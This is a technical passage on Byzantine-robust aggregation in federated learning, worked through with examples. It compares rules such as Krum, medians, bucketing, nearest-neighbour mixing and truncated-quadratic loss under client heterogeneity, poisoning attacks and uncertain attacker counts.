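Suppose ten honest clients train a model with one parameter. Four send 1 and six send 0, because the two groups hold different kinds of data. The average is 0.4. If the server runs Krum and allows for one attacker, each score covers the seven nearest neighbours. A client that sent 0 has five neighbours at distance 0 and two at distance 1, so its score is 2. A client that sent 1 has three neighbours at distance 0 and four at distance 1, so its score is 4. Krum returns 0, and the four clients that sent 1 have no effect on the model.

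Larger batches and momentum don't help here, because those four clients send 1 in every round. This kind of spread comes from heterogeneity, the differences between honest clients' data. Krum's original guarantee assumes there is no heterogeneity.

### Failure without an attacker

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, produced this failure on MNIST with no attackers. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, as in their test with batches of one example. They sorted the training images by digit and cut the sorted list into equal parts, one per client, so about half the clients held only the most common digit. They report 20 clients in the main text and 24 in the appendix.

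| Rule | Accuracy, shuffled data | Accuracy, sorted data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The two most common digits make up about 75% of the test images, and the three most common about 88%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models trained with Krum and the two medians had learned only two or three digits. A hospital with rare cases could lose its influence on a shared model in the same way, even without an attacker.

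Centered clipping matched averaging in this test. The clipping radius was 10 and there were no attackers, so the server probably shortened few updates, which would make the two methods almost the same.

### The mimic attack

Attackers can make the imbalance worse with the mimic attack, in which they all send the same update as one chosen honest client. The server can't filter out the copies without also filtering out that client's update.

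The attackers first watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data to find the direction in which the updates vary most. In each later round, they copy the client whose update extends furthest in that direction. This requires seeing other clients' updates, but an attacker without that access might still imitate an unusual client by training on data similar to that client's.

Krum is especially vulnerable to attackers who copy an honest client's update, because the copies are neighbours at distance zero. Suppose five of 25 clients are attackers who all copy the same honest update, and all honest updates are the same squared distance D apart. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. The copied update has five neighbours at distance zero, so its score is 13D, while every other honest update scores 18D. Krum therefore selects the copied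 update unless its squared distance from the others is more than about 1.4D.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with these numbers of clients on MNIST, with all ten digits equally common.

| Rule | Accuracy, shuffled data | Accuracy, sorted data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
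| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

Copying an honest client does almost no harm when the data are shuffled, because its update is as good as any other client's. Every robust rule did worse than averaging when the data were sorted. Averaging gives the copied client a weight of 6/25 instead of 1/25, which distorts the model only moderately.

### The robustness coefficient

Krum's original criterion, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, can't describe these failures. It compares the rule's expected output with one true gradient around which all honest updates scatter, and with heterogeneous data each client has its own true gradient. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a criterion that doesn't assume a common gradient. Let S be any group of n − f updates and ū its average. An aggregation rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for every possible set of n updates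 and every such group,

‖F − ū‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖uᵢ − ū‖² over the updates in S)

The left side is the squared error of the output if S is the honest group, and the average on the right is the spread of that group. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. Under this definition, κ can be any value that satisfies the inequality, so a rule has many. Bareilles and colleagues reserve the name for the smallest one, so that rules can be compared by a single number.

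The new criterion contains no probabilities and limits the error in every round, whereas the old one limits only the average over random draws. It also has no noise condition, so it still gives a limit, though a looser one, when honest updates spread so widely that the old criterion may not apply.

In the opening example, S can be the four clients that sent 1 and five of those that sent 0. The values they sent have an average of 4/9 and a spread of 20/81. Krum returns 0, so its squared error is 16/81, and its κ for ten clients and one attacker is at least 16/20, or 0.8. Bareilles and colleagues use this construction to derive a lower bound for Krum with any number of clients.

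### The error that no rule can remove

Every aggregation rule has a κ of at least f/(n − 2f). To see why, suppose nine clients send 0 and one sends 1, and the server must allow for one attacker.

1. If the nine zeros are the honest group, their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0.
2. The honest group might instead be the client that sent 1 and eight of the others. Its average is then 1/9 and its spread is 8/81.
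3. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 in both. Its squared error in the second case is 1/81, which is one eighth of the spread.

The formula also gives 1/(10 − 2) = 1/8. With 20 clients, the minimum is about 0.06 for one attacker and 0.33 for four. The minimum grows without limit as the number of attackers approaches half the number of clients.

#### From one round to a trained model

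The coefficient matters for training because the server repeats its error in every round. Suppose honest clients compute gradients on all their data, so there is no noise. Let g be the average of their gradients, and let G² be an upper limit on the spread of those gradients at any parameters. The server's output then differs from g by an error e with ‖e‖² ≤ κG². If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of movement and the step size is 1/L, each round satisfies

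new loss ≤ old loss − (‖g‖² − ‖e‖²) / (2L)

The loss is sure to fall only while ‖g‖² is greater than κG². Adding up this inequality over T rounds gives

average of ‖g‖² ≤ κG² + 2L · (initial loss − lowest possible loss) / T

The second term goes to zero with longer training, but the first stays. Allouah and colleagues proved a similar result when clients use small batches and momentum, where the remaining error is at most 36κG².

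The server also has to choose a final model without seeing g. Allouah and colleagues have the server keep the model from the round with the shortest output, and they state a limit of 4κG² for long runs. Their proof uses the length of that output as if it were the length of the gradient. Accounting for the difference raises the limit to 9κG², which is still proportional to κ and G².

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some such error is unavoidable however long training runs. In the version by Allouah and colleagues, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

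¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²

The proof relies on the same difficulty of telling attackers from an honest minority. Some clients have a loss minimized at zero, and f others have a loss minimized elsewhere. The model should move partway towards the second minimum if those f clients are honest, but not if they are attackers. Earlier rounds don't help the server decide, because the f clients behave the same way in every round. The proof assumes the server has no trusted examples of its own, so the bound need not apply to methods like FLTrust, where it does.

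#### When clients can all agree

The error can vanish if one model fits every honest client's data. The honest clients' gradients are then all zero at that model, so the spread between them disappears as training approaches it. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that this spread is at most B²·‖g‖², where g is the average honest gradient. They prove that training converges if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where δ is the share of attackers and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and 10% attackers, B² must be below 1/6, so a typical honest client's gradient can differ from the average by at most 41% of the average's length.

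Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) argue that most realistic networks have enough parameters to fit every client's data. They found that B², which bounds how far clients' gradients differ relative to the average gradient, fell as they enlarged their network. Their argument is plausible for handwritten digits, where clients agree on what a 7 is, but less so for phone keyboards, where two people may finish the same sentence differently and no model can predict both with certainty.

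### Bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum

The robustness coefficient is easier to bound than to calculate, so the table gives known lower and upper bounds for 20 clients. The bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum are for versions that count one more neighbour than the original, with m = n − f for Multi-Krum.

| Rule | κ with 1 attacker | κ with 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.06 | 0.33 |
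| Krum | 0.90 to 6.2 | 1.29 to 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.22 to 1.9 | 1.33 to 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.90 to 4.5 | 1.00 to 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 to 0.35 | 0.33 to 2.7 |

The bounds for the median and the trimmed mean come from Allouah and colleagues, whose upper bound for Krum with four attackers was 8. Bareilles and colleagues lowered it slightly, to (√2 + 1)²·(n − f)/(n − 2f), or about 7.8, and added the first bounds of this kind for Multi-Krum. Their main theorem has the inequality reversed, as a lower bound on κ, but the text and the two theorems it combines make clear that it is an upper bound.

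Krum and the median have a κ near 1 or higher even with a single attacker, because they can return the value sent by a bare majority. If half the honest clients send −1 and half send 1, one attacker who sends 1 makes both return 1. The trimmed mean averages most of the values, so its κ is lower when there are fewer attackers.

The published bounds don't show whether Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum. With four attackers, Krum's true coefficient could be 1.3 and Multi-Krum's 4.4. With no attackers, Multi-Krum is the same as averaging and makes no error, but the formula for its upper bound still gives 1.

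Bareilles and colleagues' own lemmas lead to a tighter bound. The selected group and the honest group each contain n − f updates and differ in at most f of them. The updates they share cancel in the difference between the two averages, so only the ones that differ need a bound. This gives

κ ≤ (2f/(n − f)) · (1 + (√(2(n − f)) + √f)² / (n − 2f))

For 20 clients, the result is about 2.9 with four attackers and 0.41 with one. Krum's coefficient is never below 0.90, so Multi-Krum has the better worst case when one of the 20 clients is an attacker.

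#### A milder noise condition

The coefficient can also be used to settle whether Krum needs gradients with as little noise as Blanchard and colleagues' proof required, which they left open. If honest updates are i.i.d. around g, their expected spread is at most dσ². The expected output of a rule with coefficient κ therefore lies within √κ·√d·σ of g and points in roughly the right direction whenever √κ·√d·σ < ‖g‖. This is the noise condition from their proof with √κ in place of η.

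√κ is at most 2.8 both for 20 clients with four attackers and for 100 clients with 20 attackers, while η rises from 9.5 to 36.1. In the 100-client case, if the noise of a single example is as long as the gradient, the required batch falls from 1,304 examples to 8. The condition no longer becomes stricter as clients join, provided the share of attackers stays the same. Much of the apparent strictness of Krum's guarantee therefore came from the 2017 proof, at least for the version with the extra neighbour.

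The bounds guarantee less when clients' data differ. With a κ of 7.8, training is guaranteed to make progress only until the gradient's length falls to about 2.8 times the typical difference between one client's gradient and the average. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) still describes the robustness of Krum, Multi-Krum and the medians on such data as unclear. The error has a proven limit, but it is too loose for an operator to predict accuracy from it.

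### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed making the updates more alike before the server compares them:

1. The server shuffles the n updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates each.
3. It averages each bucket.
4. It applies Krum or another rule to the averages.

Suppose the server applies this to the four ones and six zeros, with s = 2. If the shuffle pairs each 1 with a 0, the bucket averages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and Krum returns 0.5. If the ones fill two buckets, the averages are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and Krum returns 0 as before. Over all shuffles, Krum returns 0.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.33, fairly close to the true average of 0.4.

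In general, averaging updates in buckets of s divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. Bucketing takes little computation, and with s = 2, Krum has a quarter as many pairs to compare. But one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket, so the share of Byzantine inputs can be up to s times as high.

The guarantee applies when the bucket size s is the largest whole number that keeps the share of Byzantine bucket averages within the aggregation rule's limit. Krum with bucketing then has an expected squared error proportional to the share of attackers, which is the best possible order. But the proof for Krum requires fewer than a quarter of the bucket averages to be Byzantine, so it allows buckets of two only when attackers make up less than an eighth of the clients. With four attackers among 20 clients, it allows no bucketing.

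#### What it gained

The table gives accuracy on sorted MNIST data in the two tests described above, with and without buckets of two.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
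| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Karimireddy and colleagues say that bucketing overcomes these failures. That fits the results for the geometric median, but even with bucketing, Krum was almost 40 points behind plain averaging under the mimic attack.

They also recorded which clients Krum selected when a few of the 20 clients flipped their labels. Without bucketing, Krum selected an attacker in almost every round. The honest clients each held only one or two digits, while the attackers had access to the whole dataset, so the attackers' updates were probably more typical than any honest client's. With bucketing, Krum drew on the clients much more evenly.

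In a broader test with five attackers among 25 clients, bucketing improved almost every aggregation rule against five attacks. Momentum alone was not enough against the *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation attacks.

#### The case against random buckets

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces heterogeneity only on average. An unlucky shuffle can leave the inputs as different as before, as when the two pairs of ones end up together, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds.

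Bucketing also usually raises the share of Byzantine inputs. With four attackers among 20 clients and buckets of two, all four land in different buckets in about 69% of rounds, which makes 40% of the inputs Byzantine. With five attackers, half the buckets contain an attacker in about 52% of rounds, and no aggregation rule can tolerate that. Buckets of three would be worse, since four attackers could corrupt four of the seven buckets.

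### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues' alternative also averages updates in advance, but it chooses them by distance instead of at random:

1. For each client's update, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of those n − f.
3. It applies Krum or another rule to the n resulting averages.

In the opening example, with f = 1, each average covers nine updates. A client that sent 1 gets the average of four ones and five zeros, which is 0.44. A client that sent 0 gets the average of six zeros and three ones, which is 0.33. Krum returns 0.33 in every round. This equals the mean result of bucketing, without the swings between 0 and 0.5. If the server has to allow for three attackers, each average covers only seven updates, and Krum returns 0.14.

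Mixing protects against attackers because distant updates don't enter an honest client's average. At most f of the n − f updates in that average can be Byzantine, and each of them lies at least as close to the client as any honest update left out. Allouah and colleagues used this to prove that mixing reduces a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

κ′ = (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

For any rule whose own κ stays bounded, this is proportional to the share of attackers, which is the best possible order. It holds in every round as long as attackers are a minority of the clients.

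Because of the constant 8, mixing improves the proven bound for Krum only when attackers make up less than about 10% of clients. With one attacker among 20 clients, mixing lowers Krum's upper bound from 6.2 to 3.0. With four attackers, the bound with mixing is about 17.5, more than twice the bound for Krum alone. Mixing and Krum both take time of order n²d, so mixing does not change how Krum's running time grows, but it makes rules such as the median considerably slower.

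#### Worst results under five attacks

Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them attackers. The honest clients held very uneven shares of the ten digits and used momentum with β = 0.9. The five attacks were *A Little Is Enough*, inner product manipulation, label flipping, reversed updates and mimic. For each attack, they took the highest accuracy the model reached during training. The table gives the lowest of these five accuracies.

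| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0%, so even the best combination lost 19 points. Under *A Little Is Enough*, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. But an operator can't choose which attack to face, and without mixing, each rule failed against at least one.

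The attackers made up 24% of clients, well above the 10% at which the proof stops showing a benefit for Krum, so the guarantee doesn't explain these gains. κ also doesn't predict how well a rule performs when used alone. For these numbers of clients, the upper bound on κ is 3.9 for the trimmed mean and 8.3 for the geometric median, yet the trimmed mean did much worse. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean, whose coefficient is already of the best possible order.

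The mimic attack was much less harmful here than in the earlier tests, and Krum alone reached 86.8% accuracy against it. The honest clients' use of momentum and the choice to measure the best accuracy during training may each explain part of the difference.

On CIFAR-10, with two attackers among 17 clients and moderately uneven data, the *A Little Is Enough* attack kept both medians near 10% accuracy with bucketing, no better than guessing. Mixing did much better with every rule. Label flipping was a weak attack, and the models trained well under it with either method.

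### Discarding distant updates: the truncated-quadratic rule

Newer proposals try to handle heterogeneity in the aggregation rule itself. *ProDiGy* (2025) uses both proximity and dissimilarity between updates. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) modifies centered clipping, which had done well in the bucketing experiments.

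Centered clipping pulls a distant update back to the radius τ but still counts it, so attackers far away keep pulling the output towards them. The truncated-quadratic rule gives an update no weight if it lies more than τ from the server's current estimate v:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (uᵢ − v), over the updates within τ of v

The server repeats this step, ten times in the experiments. The rule is named after the loss it minimises, which grows with the square of the distance up to τ and then stays constant.

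Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, two attackers each send 9, and the server starts from v = 1 with τ = 0.5. The first step leaves out 1.6 and both 9s because they are more than τ from v, and v moves to 1.07. After a second step, 1.6 is within τ of v, and v eventually settles at 1.22, the exact honest average. Centered clipping with the same radius settles at about 1.43. If the attackers send 1.6 instead, both rules count their values in full and settle at 1.33.

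#### Choosing the threshold

The proof uses a threshold that depends on quantities the server can't observe:

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (D² + V)

D is the distance from v to the honest average, and V is the honest spread. With this threshold, the rule's coefficient is at most 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))) for any share δ of attackers below one half. This bound is 4.0 at 20% attackers and 14 at 30%, which is worse than Krum's bound of about 10 at 30%. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for centered clipping with the ideal radius, whereas the original proof for that rule covered only up to 10% attackers.

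In practice the server estimates the honest average by the coordinate-wise median. It estimates the spread from the median distance to that median, separately for each parameter. These estimates can fail to reflect an honest minority. If four updates are 1 and six are 0, the median and the median distance from it are both 0. If the server starts from the median, the estimated threshold is 0 and the rule returns 0, as Krum does. If it starts from the average and allows for one attacker, the threshold is 1.2, every update counts and the rule returns 0.4. The published algorithm doesn't specify a starting point.

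#### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST with six attackers among 20 clients. They distributed part of the data at random and the rest sorted by digit. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across six attacks.

| Rule | 50% sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 50.3% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 33.6% | 10.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
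| Geometric median | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Truncated-quadratic | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% |

On CIFAR-10, with four attackers among 25 clients and 40% of the data sorted, the truncated-quadratic rule's lowest accuracy was 68.2%. The lowest accuracy was 53.3% for the geometric median, the next best rule, and 39.9% for Krum.

They also combined the older rules with bucketing and mixing on MNIST, testing only the inner product manipulation attack. With half the data sorted, the rules failed with bucketing when more than four of the 20 clients were attackers, as expected from the number of spoiled buckets. With mixing, they stayed accurate with up to nine attackers. But with six attackers and more than 80% of the data sorted, the rules failed even with mixing. The truncated-quadratic rule was the most accurate throughout.

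The choice of attack favoured a rule that discards distant updates. Wang and colleagues enlarged inner product manipulation so that, with six attackers among 20 clients, each malicious update was about seven times as long as the honest average. The original version, used against Krum, had short updates, which are harder to separate from honest ones. Against *A Little Is Enough*, which also stays close to the honest updates, the truncated-quadratic rule reached 93.4% with half the data sorted, and a rule equivalent to centered clipping reached 95.1%.

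None of the six attacks adapted to the threshold. Attackers who knew the threshold could place their updates just inside it, where they count in full. If 20% of clients did this and every honest update also stayed inside, the squared error would be one third of the honest spread, the minimum any rule must allow. Attackers could do more harm by shifting the estimate far enough that unusual honest clients fall outside the threshold.

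## When the number of attackers is unknown

Krum scores each update by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so the server needs a value for f, the number of attackers, before it can compute any scores. Researchers usually supply the true number because they placed the attackers themselves, but an operator has to guess. Below, f̂ is the guess and f is the true number.

### Guessing too low

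An honest client's score leaves out f̂ + 1 other clients, and the original proof needs at least one of them to be honest. If f̂ is smaller than f, all f̂ + 1 may be attackers, and the proof fails.

If the server underestimates the number of attackers, how far they can move Krum's output depends on the size of the error. If the guess is one too low, the server counts n − f − 1 neighbours, where f is the true number of attackers. This is the variant Krum\*, which has its own proof. If the guess is two too low, every honest client's score must include an attacker, but this doesn't let the attackers move the output far. If it is three or more too low, they can move the output anywhere.

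Suppose there are 16 honest clients and four attackers, and the server guesses f̂ = 1. Each client's score then covers 17 of the 19 other clients. The honest clients all send values close to 0, three attackers send 800, and the fourth sends 90.

- An honest client's score leaves out two of the 800s but has to count the third, so it is about 800² + 90² = 648,100.
- The fourth attacker's score also leaves out two of the 800s. It is 16 × 90² + 710² = 633,700.

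Krum returns 90, and it would return 90,000 if the attackers multiplied their values by a thousand. With f̂ = 2, an honest value's score would exclude all three 800s and fall to 8,100, so Krum would return an honest value. The trimmed mean has no such margin for underestimating the number of attackers, since a guess that is one too low lets an extreme value through.

### Guessing too high

Guessing too high makes the server discard information from honest clients. With 20 clients and f̂ = 8, the trimmed mean drops 16 of the 20 values for each parameter and averages the remaining four. Multi-Krum with m = n − f̂ averages 12 updates, so if nobody is attacking, it discards eight honest ones.

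Krum selects one update whatever the guess f̂ for the number of attackers, but a higher guess means it scores each update against fewer neighbours. With 20 clients, raising f̂ from 4 to 8 cuts the number of neighbours from 14 to 10, so identical malicious updates make up a larger share of each other's neighbours. Suppose four attackers all copy one unusual honest client, as in the mimic attack, and the other honest updates are all the same squared distance D apart. With f̂ = 4, Krum selects the copied update if its squared distance from the others is below 1.4D. With f̂ = 8, the limit rises to 1.67D. The original noise condition also becomes stricter. Its factor η rises from 9.5 to 28.4, so clients would need batches about nine times as large to meet it.

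### What a wrong guess costs in theory

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out how the damage depends on f̂ and f. In their model, honest clients take one or more gradient steps on all their data, so their gradients contain no noise, and the spread between those gradients is at most G². The server uses a rule whose squared error is at most κ times the honest spread when there are f̂ attackers, where κ is a finite number called the robustness coefficient.

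When the guess for the number of attackers is too low, an aggregation rule that relies on it can provably have no finite κ, as is the case for the trimmed mean. Training can then diverge from any starting point, even on a loss where gradient descent would normally reach the minimum. This result doesn't apply to the coordinate-wise median, for example, because that rule doesn't use a guess.

For high guesses, they proved that κ is at least

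f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

This extends the minimum of f/(n − 2f) for a correct guess, by the same argument. With 20 clients, four attackers and a guess of eight, suppose eight honest clients send 1 and the other twelve clients, including the attackers, send 0. The rule must return 0, because the twelve might be the whole honest group. But the honest average is ½ and the honest spread is ¼, so the squared error equals the spread and κ is at least 1, compared with a minimum of one third for the correct guess.

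For Krum, in the version that counts one more neighbour than the original, Chen and colleagues give an upper bound of

κ ≤ 6(n − f) / (n − f − f̂)

With 20 clients and four attackers, this value is 8 if the guess is 4 and 12 if the guess is 8. Doubling the guess therefore raises the upper limit on the squared error by half and the upper limit on the length of the error by 22%. Krum's actual error may grow by less.

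Combining Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing gives a bound of 84f̂/(n − f − f̂). This grows in the same way as the minimum for any rule, so Chen and colleagues call the minimum order-optimal. For the same 20 clients, however, the bound is 28 for a guess of 4 and 84 for a guess of 8, far worse than the bounds for Krum alone.

Preparing for attackers can increase error even when nobody attacks. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved that the worst-case error without attackers grows with the number a rule can tolerate. With f = 0, the minimum κ is f̂/(n − f̂), which for 20 clients is 0.25 if the guess f̂ is 4 and 0.67 if it is 8. The coordinate-wise median needs no guess, but its κ for 20 clients with no attackers is 9/11, or 0.82, the same as the minimum for the largest possible guess, 9.

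The same expression applies to training. Chen and colleagues constructed losses for which the average squared gradient stays at or above f̂G²/(n − f − f̂) unless the model never moves. The Byzantine clients in that construction follow the protocol, so all the harm comes from the server ignoring an honest minority. Their upper limit for long runs is 90κG², which with Krum and mixing is 7,560 times the lower limit. The theory therefore shows how the error grows with the guess, but an operator can't use it to predict how much accuracy a given guess will lose.

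#### Accuracy with wrong guesses

Chen and colleagues measured this effect for the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, with 16 clients and either no attackers or four. Each attacker sent random noise.

| Guess f̂ | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
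| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one reduced accuracy by 43 to 50 points. Overestimating it by three reduced accuracy by less than two points when clients had similar data and by 11 points when their data were very uneven. An operator of this system should therefore guess high, unless the clients' data differ a lot and attacks are unlikely.

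When the guess was four attackers and the data was uneven, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, probably because the attackers' extreme values were discarded in place of some honest ones.

Guessing too few attackers would affect Krum differently. Random noise lies far from everything, including other random noise, so even with f̂ = 0 an attacker's score would be the sum of 14 large distances, while an honest client's would include only three. Krum would almost certainly pass this test with any guess, but the same isn't true of the test with values of 800 and 90.

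### Sampling makes the number vary

If the server samples clients, f changes from round to round, even when the share of attackers in the population is fixed and known. Suppose 10% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 20 clients per round. The number of attackers per round follows a binomial distribution with a mean of two, so some rounds have many more. The last two columns of the table apply the bounds of Chen and colleagues to a round with exactly two attackers.

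| Guess f̂ | Rounds in 1,000 with more attackers than the guess | Minimum κ for any rule | Upper bound on κ for Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 323 | 0.13 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 43 | 0.29 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 10.8 |

If f̂ is set to twice the average number of attackers, about 43 rounds in 1,000 still fall outside the guarantee. Attackers can take full control of Krum when they outnumber the guess by at least three. With f̂ = 4, that requires at least seven attackers in one round, which happens in about 2.4 rounds per 1,000, and a single such round can ruin the model. The highest guess that Krum's condition n > 2f + 2 allows is 8, which the number of attackers almost never exceeds. This guess seems best for Krum here, since it raises Krum's upper bound only from 7.7 to 10.8. The trade-off is harder for the trimmed mean, which would average only four values per parameter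 with the same guess.

#### How many clients to sample

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned this calculation into a rule for choosing the sample size. Let β be the share of attackers in the population, T the number of rounds and P the desired probability that no round has more than f̂ attackers among its n clients. It is enough that

n ≥ ln(T/(1 − P)) / D(f̂/n, β)

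where D(a, β) = a·ln(a/β) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − β)) measures how far the tolerated share a lies above the true share. If the formula asks for more clients than exist, the server samples all of them.

They derive two sample sizes from this. Below the first, there may be no f̂ smaller than half the sample that satisfies the condition. Above the second, sampling more clients no longer improves the order of the error that attackers cause. The table applies their formulas to 1,000 rounds and a probability of 99%.

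| Share of attackers | Smallest sample | Sample at which the gain levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,872 |
| 10% | 28 | 389 |
| 20% | 60 | 196 |
| 30% | 150 | 325 |

With the smallest sample, the server has to set f̂, its guess at the number of attackers, very high. When 10% of clients are attackers and the server samples 28, it has to set f̂ = 13, nearly half the sample, and the minimum κ for a round with 13 attackers is 6.5. With 389 clients it can set f̂ = 71, or 18% of the sample, and the minimum falls to 0.29. When attackers are very rare, the server needs a large sample before it can safely set f̂ close to their true share.

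The formula gives a larger sample than necessary. By the exact binomial calculation, sampling 20 clients is enough at 10% attackers if the rule tolerates nine attackers, as Krum\* does. The original Krum tolerates eight, and the probability that no sample exceeds that limit in 1,000 rounds is about 94%. In a 500-round experiment on FEMNIST with 30 attackers among 150 clients, using mixing and the trimmed mean, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, while the formula gives 57. Allouah and colleagues also proved that samples much smaller than their threshold are unsafe, but how much smaller depends on a constant factor.

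#### Several local steps

The same paper covers clients that take K local steps before sending an update, which Krum's original analysis did not. For any rule with a finite κ, the average squared gradient over a long run is at most about

165κ·(V/K + 6G²)

where V is the variance of the noise in one local gradient and G² again limits the spread between honest clients' gradients. More local steps reduce the first term because each update averages the noise of K batches. The drift between clients adds a separate error, but with small enough steps it disappears as training gets longer. The proof requires the local step size to shrink in proportion to 1/K, so the effect resembles using a batch K times as large.

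Local steps matter most for phones, because they reduce noise within a single round, whereas client momentum needs many rounds from the same client. Local steps do not reduce G², which measures the differences between clients' data. When Allouah and colleagues raised the number of local steps, K, from 5 to 35 in tests on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy improved against the stronger attacks.

### Surviving a round with too many attackers

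Instead of making bad rounds rare, the server can limit the harm they do. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, do this by having clients send changes in their gradients:

1. In most rounds, each sampled client computes how much its gradient has changed since the previous model and sends that change.
2. The server shortens any change that is longer than 2L times the distance the model has just moved. L is the most that a gradient can change per unit of movement, so an honest change should rarely be longer.
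3. It applies a robust rule to the changes and adds the result to its running estimate of the gradient.
4. With a small probability q, the round is instead a large one, in which more clients send complete gradients and the server computes a fresh estimate.

Even if every sampled client is malicious, an ordinary round can shift the estimate only by a limited amount, and this limit shrinks as the model converges. The proof therefore allows an ordinary round to sample a single client. It covers Krum only when combined with bucketing.

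The large rounds are the main obstacle in practice, because each must include enough clients to keep the attackers within the rule's limit even if all of them took part. If 100 of 1,000 clients are attackers and the rule tolerates a quarter, a large round needs 400 clients. With the same share of attackers among a billion phones, it would need 400 million. Making large rounds rarer increases the error that remains from differences between clients' data, in proportion to 1/q.

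To test the method, Malinovsky and colleagues devised the shift-back attack. Malicious clients behave honestly until they have a majority in a round, then send the vector that returns the model to its starting point. With five attackers among 20 clients and four sampled per round, they have a majority in about 3% of rounds. Those rounds were enough to keep a logistic regression model at its starting point when the server did not clip. With clipping, training converged to the exact solution, but this was the easiest case because every client had access to the whole dataset.

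For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues used a version with client momentum that their proof doesn't cover. On MNIST with uneven data, neither of the two rules they tested withstood the shift-back attack without clipping, and clipping did not reduce accuracy under the other attacks. The momentum version measures each update relative to the server's previous output, as centered clipping does, so attacks on that reference point might work here too, but they did not test one.

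#### Remembering absent clients

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) keeps attackers in the minority in each round by including clients that were not sampled in that round. The server stores the latest momentum vector from every client. Each round, it applies the robust rule to all n vectors, using fresh ones from the sampled clients and slightly shrunk stored ones from the rest. If 20% of all clients are malicious, 20% of the rule's inputs are malicious in every round, regardless of which clients are sampled.

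Otsuka and colleagues tested the method with 25 clients, five of them attackers, and gave each client a 10% chance of taking part in a round. Attackers then outnumber honest participants in about 7% of rounds. On CIFAR-10, methods that used only the sampled clients collapsed in the first pass through the data. Their method, combined with centered clipping, was the most accurate in most settings. It did poorly with some other aggregation rules, and Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to those rules' lower tolerance for attackers.

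The proof covers a far smaller share of attackers than the experiments do. In Otsuka and colleagues' example with noiseless gradients, the share of attackers has to be below 1/(600(1 − p)), where p is the probability of taking part. At p = 0.1 that is about 0.19%, roughly a hundredth of the share in the experiments. They call this condition mild because it doesn't tighten further as p approaches zero. The condition loosens in long runs with noisy gradients.

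The server also has to recognise each client and store a full-length vector for it, which rules out phone systems whose server keeps no client identifiers. The proof assumes that every client takes part in the first round.

### Fake clients

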